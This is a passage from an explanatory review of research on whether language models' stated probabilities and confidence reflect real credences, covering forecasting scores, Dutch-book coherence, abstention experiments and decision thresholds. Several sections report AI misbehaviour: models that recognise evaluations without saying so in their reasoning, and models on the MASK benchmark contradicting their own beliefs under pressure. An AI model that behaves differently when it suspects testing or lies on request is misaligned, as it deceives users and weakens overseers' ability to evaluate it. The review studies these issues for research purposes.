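If the model rarely mentions testing, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers the estimate only from 0.45 to 0.43, while a single mention raises it to 0.74. Sampling more traces helps because, with a mention rate of 10%, finding no mention in ten independent traces of the same prompt would lower the estimate to 0.29.

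Real mention rates can be lower than 10%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for individual turns in the company's behavioural tests. Internal activations alone suggested that the model was aware of being tested in 6.5% of turns, the text alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. The model therefore mentioned testing in only about 4% of the turns with clear internal signs of awareness. If we exclude the 9.4% of turns where those signs were ambiguous, clear signs appeared in 7.5% of the remaining turns and in 7.3% of those where the model didn't mention testing, so its silence was almost no evidence that it was unaware. This calculation depends on Anthropic's reading of the activations, which may have the same weaknesses as the methods in Donnelly and colleagues' comparison.

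Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* offers a partial explanation. The method inserts "The user might be testing" after each sentence in a trace and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the phrase's tokens. For Kimi K2.5 on Fortress, a set of safety tests, whether the trace mentioned testing explained only 0.4% of the variance in the result. Whether any of 100 traces from the same prompt mentioned it explained 24.9%. Whether a particular trace mentions testing therefore seems to be largely a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the prompt.

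The inserted sentence's probability was also more informative than counting remarks. Measured on a single trace, it separated Fortress from ordinary conversations with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the share of 100 traces that mentioned testing. But a model could be sure it was being tested and still give that exact sentence a tiny probability, so the method can rank prompts but can't supply a credence.

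When a trace doesn't mention a belief, that is sometimes good evidence that the model isn't acting on it. UK AISI's *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* tested a model trained on documents saying that evaluators prefer Python code with type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a function accepts. When the model could reason, it used type hints in about 70% of answers if told it was being evaluated and 12% if told it was in ordinary use. Nearly all of the extra use came with an explicit mention of evaluation in the trace, so for this model, in this setting, a trace that didn't mention evaluation suggested that the model wasn't acting on a belief that it was being evaluated.

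The same experiment shows how easily that can change. The experimenter took traces that mentioned evaluation and had the model write them again until they no longer did. About half of the resulting answers still had type hints, far more than the usual 10% or so. The prompts had not changed, so the absence of any mention resulted from the selection and no longer reflected what the model had recognised. Training a model against such remarks could have a similar effect.

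Mention rates also vary between models and topics. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints, and counted how often the trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that appealed to consistency, the average across models was 35.5%. A reader who used one model's mention rate to interpret an omission in another model's trace could therefore be badly wrong, and couldn't detect the mistake from the trace.

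### Forecasts of events

In forecasting, the question states the claim, so the model has to give it a probability, which is then compared with whether the event happens. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, all settled after the models' training data ended so that the models could not remember the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, where lower is better. The paper puts superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, at 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions.

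Such scores depend heavily on the questions. On another benchmark, ForecastBench, superforecasters scored 0.096, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). In the same 2024 comparison, the best language model scored 0.136, or 0.122 with access to human crowd forecasts. Superforecasters' skill probably did not double between the two benchmarks, so most of the difference in their scores probably comes from the questions.

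A forecaster may score well without reading the questions. If only 10% of the events in a set happen, always answering 10% gives a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore uses 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket to compare models with a baseline that uses only how often events happen.

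These comparisons can show that a model's forecasts contain information about the future, but the outcome is a poor reference for its credence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that proper scoring rules encourage forecasters to state what they believe, but the score cannot confirm that a model did so. For example, a model that sees the crowd's forecast might copy the number without using it anywhere else, and its score would improve just as much as if the forecast had persuaded it.

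One could look for such a mismatch in the model's other behaviour. If a model forecasts an 80% chance of an airline strike, any travel plans it makes for that week should allow for one. An easier check is to ask separately for the probability that the strike will not happen, since the two forecasts should add up to 100%. Neither check requires knowing the outcome, and neither does Sarfati and colleagues' test, in which they removed a news article and compared the changes in the forecast and the activations.

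### Beliefs under pressure: the MASK benchmark

MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier, compares a model's statements with its own answer under neutral conditions, so a false belief doesn't count against the model. Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and, for claims that are either true or false, add two indirect questions. A judge model converts each reply into a definite position on the claim. If the positions conflict, they count the tested model as having no belief. A separate prompt gives the tested model a reason to state something else, for instance in a press release.

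Across 1,500 examples, Grok 2 contradicted its neutral answer 63.0% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6%. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them.

The reference records the model's answer but not the model's credence in it. A model with a credence of 0.6 that always gives the likelier answer would pass the consistency checks as easily as one with a credence of 0.99. If either model then gave the opposite answer under pressure, MASK would record the same lie. In one group of the benchmark's examples, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, and the researchers assume that the model believes them instead of asking it a neutral question.

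An undetected error is most likely when the pressure prompt changes the belief. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by excluding prompts that claim to present new evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a belief can change without any evidence. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Comparing the claim with Gemini's neutral answer would classify it as a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself.

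With MASK's own prompts, the more likely problem is that the model treats the scene as fiction. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who had to hide a security breach from the US president, and it answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. After MASK prompts, Gemini almost always gave its real identity again when told "You can stop roleplaying now."

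Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that the models know when they are lying. After GPT-4o had replied under pressure, they took it out of its role and asked whether its statement had been true. Its answers matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. But this follow-up largely restores the neutral conditions, so if the pressure had briefly changed the model's belief, the model would probably return to its neutral answer and call the earlier statement false. The agreement therefore supports using the neutral answer to measure what the model believes afterwards, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model believed while making the statement.

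Smith and colleagues also asked four Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like these in ordinary use. Three of the four rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher for MASK prompts but seldom for real ones. The question may have prompted some of this suspicion, as in the direct tests of evaluation awareness. But MASK's definition of a lie requires the speaker to intend that someone accept the false statement as true. Its verdicts therefore depend partly on the model's credence that the scene is real, which the benchmark does not measure.

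## Do these numbers measure what the model believes?

We can test whether a number obtained from a language model behaves like a credence by checking whether it fits with the model's other probabilities, guides the model's choices, responds to evidence and stays stable across different ways of asking. The same tests apply to people. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 60% should put the chance of a dry day at 40%, be more willing to carry an umbrella than they would be at 20%, lower the figure if the sky clears, and give much the same answer however the question is worded. Meeting these tests is a reason to call the 60% a credence, even if the forecast turns out to be inaccurate.

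*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes a similar list for internal representations, such as a direction that a probe finds in a model's activations. The representation should be coherent, which includes giving the same answer to sentences with the same meaning, and the model should use it in deciding what to write. It should also be uniform, meaning that the same way of decoding it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Accuracy is required too, but only on questions where the model ought to know the answer. All four criteria come in degrees, and people don't meet them perfectly either.

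A representation can meet any one of these standards without being a belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy alone and tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a representation of what is true.

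### The sceptical and the permissive view

Keeling and Street distinguish two meanings of "credence". Mentalists take it to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, while behaviourists take it to be a quantity derived from an agent's choices, provided those choices are consistent enough. Keeling and Street think researchers mean the mental state, because researchers mostly cite models' reports and repeated answers, not models' choices.

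These numbers may not measure what the model believes. Models learn to imitate human writing, so a model might write "75%" only because people write such things. A single report also depends on the random selection of each token. Sampling many reports helps, but their spread depends on settings that the user controls. For instance, restricting the selection to the few most likely tokens makes almost any model look consistent. Keeling and Street accept that neutral settings can remove this distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would guarantee a link between the resulting spread and a credence.

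Token probabilities apply to words, so one needs a rule that connects them to claims. Adding up every way of saying yes and rescaling the total as P(True) does still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. It is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rephrasing the question can also change the result.

These objections are convincing against equating any one number with a credence, but weaker against treating the number as a noisy measurement of one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes the second approach. It starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, experiments can determine whether a model has credences.

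*BASIL* (2025), a paper on models' tendency to agree with users, avoids the dispute by defining a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it gives when asked, and assumes nothing about its internal states. On that definition, inferring a belief from a reasoning trace only means predicting another piece of the model's output.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 60% and its negation 50%. Someone who sells it half a unit of each bet at those prices collects 0.55 and has to pay out 0.50 whatever happens, for a certain profit of 0.05. With probabilities $p$ and $q$ for a claim and its negation, the certain profit per unit staked is

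$$\frac{|p + q - 1|}{2}$$

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts them all. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this theorem to test 15 models on stock returns. The models saw 60 days of returns and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They answered 14 such questions about each stock, covering four ranges and their combinations, each in a separate conversation. The largest certain profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence, because at least one probability has to change by that much or more to make the whole set coherent.

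The average profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so making their answers coherent would require changes of about 0.2 and about 20 percentage points, respectively. Models with more coherent answers also tended to forecast better (a rank correlation of 0.91), but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150%.

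Even GPT-OSS-120B gave less coherent answers when the prompt included the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and some irrelevant remarks increased its incoherence about tenfold. The battery remark would reduce coherence if it pulled the probabilities of an event and its complement towards 70%, because the two would then add up to more than 100%. Randomness can't explain much of the model's usual incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs.

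The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt. The model may have a coherent view that it uses only when it sees the related events together, or it may adjust the numbers until they add up. Coherence within one reply is therefore weaker evidence of credence than coherence across separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, but that probabilities from different conversations often broke basic rules, such as adding up to 1.

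Other tests also find that incoherence is common but varies in size. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), at most 0.21% of the tested pairs of claims had exactly coherent probabilities, although modest adjustments usually made the rest coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested the law of total probability, which requires a claim's probability to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Seven leading models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they obeyed it. Persistent violations occurred on particular questions, were unrelated to the length of the reasoning, and were a sign that the answer was wrong.

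*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that reports may be incoherent either because the model's beliefs break the rules of probability or because the method of measuring those beliefs is inaccurate. For the models whose confidences in competing options added up to far more than 100%, the second explanation seems at least as likely, because the total depended heavily on the method.

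### Does the number respond to evidence?

Experiments with simple images provide the best evidence that token probabilities respond to the information a model is given. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, models did tasks such as deciding which of two patches had the higher contrast. The experimenters controlled the size of the difference and measured confidence as the gap between the logits of the two answers.

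As the evidence gets stronger, a noisy but rational observer should become more confident in its right answers and less confident in its wrong ones, because a wrong answer to an easy question usually means that noise only slightly outweighed the evidence. Qwen 2.5 7B did this on the contrast task, where the slope of confidence against evidence strength was +8.08 for right answers and −1.11 for wrong ones. The gap also predicted which answers were right among images of equal difficulty, so it measured more than difficulty. The pattern held on three visual tasks and one memory task but not on complex visual reasoning, so it is unclear whether the probability at the end of a long argument tracks evidence in the same way.

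Models also have trouble judging how much to update. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that answered without reasoning did not update accurately, even when a simple formula gave the right result.

### Kumaran's abstention experiments

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, tested whether stated confidence is connected to what a model does. The experiment had three steps:

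1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate request, it rates its confidence, either on a scale of ten labelled levels or from 0 to 100. It does not know what comes next.
3. Later, it sees its answer again and decides whether to commit to it, so that a (fictitious) user will see it, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

Kumaran also computed a confidence from the token probabilities of the answer options, after calibrating them on other questions. For each measure, he compared how well it predicted the decision with how well it predicted correctness:

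$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A measure that separates committed from withheld answers with an AUROC of 0.75, and right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.60, has a gap of +0.15. The table covers four models that answered without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | Gap, range | Gap, median |
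|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

(The median for the 0 to 100 scale leaves out one case in which the model almost always said 100.)

Stated confidence predicted whether the model would give or withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well. This difference alone proves little, because if a model withheld every answer it rated below 70%, its ratings would predict that decision perfectly even if they were only a rough estimate of correctness.

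Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. He fitted a straight line that predicts the stated confidence $v_i$ from the token probability $t_i$, and kept the remainder:

$$r_i = v_i - (a + b\,t_i)$$

A positive $r_i$ means that the model's stated confidence was higher than its token probability would suggest. This remainder still predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and test, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from the token probabilities, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

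Kumaran then repeated the experiment with four reasoning models on four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The models saw their own reasoning trace both when they rated their confidence and when they decided, so part of the link between confidence and decisions could come from reading the same text twice. The comparison with token probabilities is also weaker here, because he had them for only seven combinations, and in four of those stated confidence predicted correctness better than they did.

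#### Activations and steering

The decision whether to abstain seems to take shape early. In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the decision probe reached only 0.68. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* had already found that models store confidence information right after an answer and retrieve it when asked for a number.

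To test for a causal effect, Kumaran took the average difference in activations between the answers with the highest and the lowest stated confidence. He computed a second direction the same way for token probabilities, then removed from the first direction whatever it shared with the second. When he pushed the activations towards low confidence along the remaining direction, Gemma 4 abstained more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model rarely abstained anyway. The part specific to token probabilities also changed the decisions, so stated confidence is not the only signal that affects them.

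This separation worked in only one model, because the two directions were too similar in Gemma 3. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had steered Gemma 3 27B along a general confidence direction, and the model's abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low end of the steering range to 7.0% at the high end.

### Readiness to commit, or belief?

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses the model's readiness to stand behind an answer. The part of it that token probabilities don't explain predicts what the model will do, but not whether the answer is correct. If stated confidence were an estimate of correctness, that part should either help predict correctness or be noise. He suggests that training may reward models for sounding suitably cautious or assertive without tying that tone to whether their answers are correct.

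One can also read the results as evidence of credence. On most accounts, guiding action is part of what makes something a credence, so a number that predicts the model's choices behaves as a credence should. It shouldn't be judged by correctness, because a model's credence can differ from the truth. For the same reason, a well-calibrated estimate can miss the model's credence completely. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even if it matches the truth poorly.

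The analysis of the remainder doesn't show whether the ratings measure belief, because a mistaken belief would produce the same result. Suppose a model is more confident in its answers when a question contains a familiar name, but no more accurate. It would rate those answers higher and commit to them more often. If its token probabilities didn't reflect the familiarity, the remainder would predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found. He expected the remainder to predict neither if the rating were purely an estimate of correctness, but that holds only if errors in the rating don't also affect the decision.

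Whether a model commits to an answer is poor evidence for telling its belief apart from its readiness to commit. Committing is so close to saying "I'm confident" that both predict nearly the same behaviour. Separating them requires choices in which the model asserts nothing, such as a bet on an outside event. A credence should guide those choices too, and it should combine sensibly with the stakes.

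### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Smolin and Wilder tested such choices on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model gave 16 separate responses. Three were assessments of a probability and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Some decisions came with explicit stakes. A bet that gains $r$ points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when $pr > 1 - p$, or

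$$p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

A model should take a bet at 2 to 1 if its credence is above 33.3%, and a bet at 9 to 1 if it is above 10%. The same thresholds appeared in other forms, such as a statement that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

The researchers then assumed that one hidden number $z$, the model's degree of belief about the case, lies behind all 16 responses. For decision $j$, the odds of acting depend on it as follows:

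$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act}_j)}{1 - P(\text{act}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The researchers inferred $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions stayed accurate for forms of decision and areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not help.

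In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also switched choices close to the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was framed as a bet.

The thresholds at which a model changes its decision are the most persuasive evidence that these numbers measure belief. A number that measured only how ill a patient looks would also predict many decisions about testing that patient, but it would not explain why a model switches near 33% at one set of odds and near 10% at another. This supports the belief interpretation for capable models, but only for single decisions about outside events. Nobody has shown that a model's confidence in its own answers works the same way.

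Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set a stricter test that assumes nothing about the model's preferences. Take all the patients to whom a model gives a 30% chance of heart disease. If the 30% reflects all the model's information about that risk, its decisions within this group should be unrelated to who is actually ill. If the patients it diagnoses with heart disease are ill more often than the rest, its decisions drew on information missing from the number. The test requires data on who is actually ill, but it works even if the model's belief about the risk is inaccurate.

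In all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks, the model's decision helped predict the illness even when its stated probability was already known. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Some of this reduction may come from random variation rather than concealment. The models gave the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so if the stated probability varies at random around a stable belief, the decision will add a little information.

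Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' choices shifted consistently towards diagnosing the illness when the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on children with fever.

Models have more trouble acting on their confidence when the stakes are high. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, a model should answer only when its credence is above 90%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models mostly kept answering under heavy penalties, even though their stated confidence was informative. They would have scored better by withholding the answers they had rated low. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) also found a mismatch between models' stated confidence and their actions.

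These failures count against both readings. A model that will commit to an answer however large the penalty for being wrong is not acting on the credence it reports, and its stated confidence can't be a good measure of its readiness to commit either. Most benchmarks reward always answering, and this habit may override whatever confidence the model has.

### Does the credence belong to the model or to one run?

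A trace can change what a model believes, so two runs of the same model may end with different credences. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times without stating a probability, then asked for one repeatedly after each trace. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the traces. A probability also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same trace than when they followed different traces about the same case.

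The same method could give a reference value for the credence at the end of a single trace. An experimenter could continue one trace many times with different bets and decisions, infer $z$ from the model's choices, and compare it with the probability a reader model estimated from the text. This comparison would not need an answer key.
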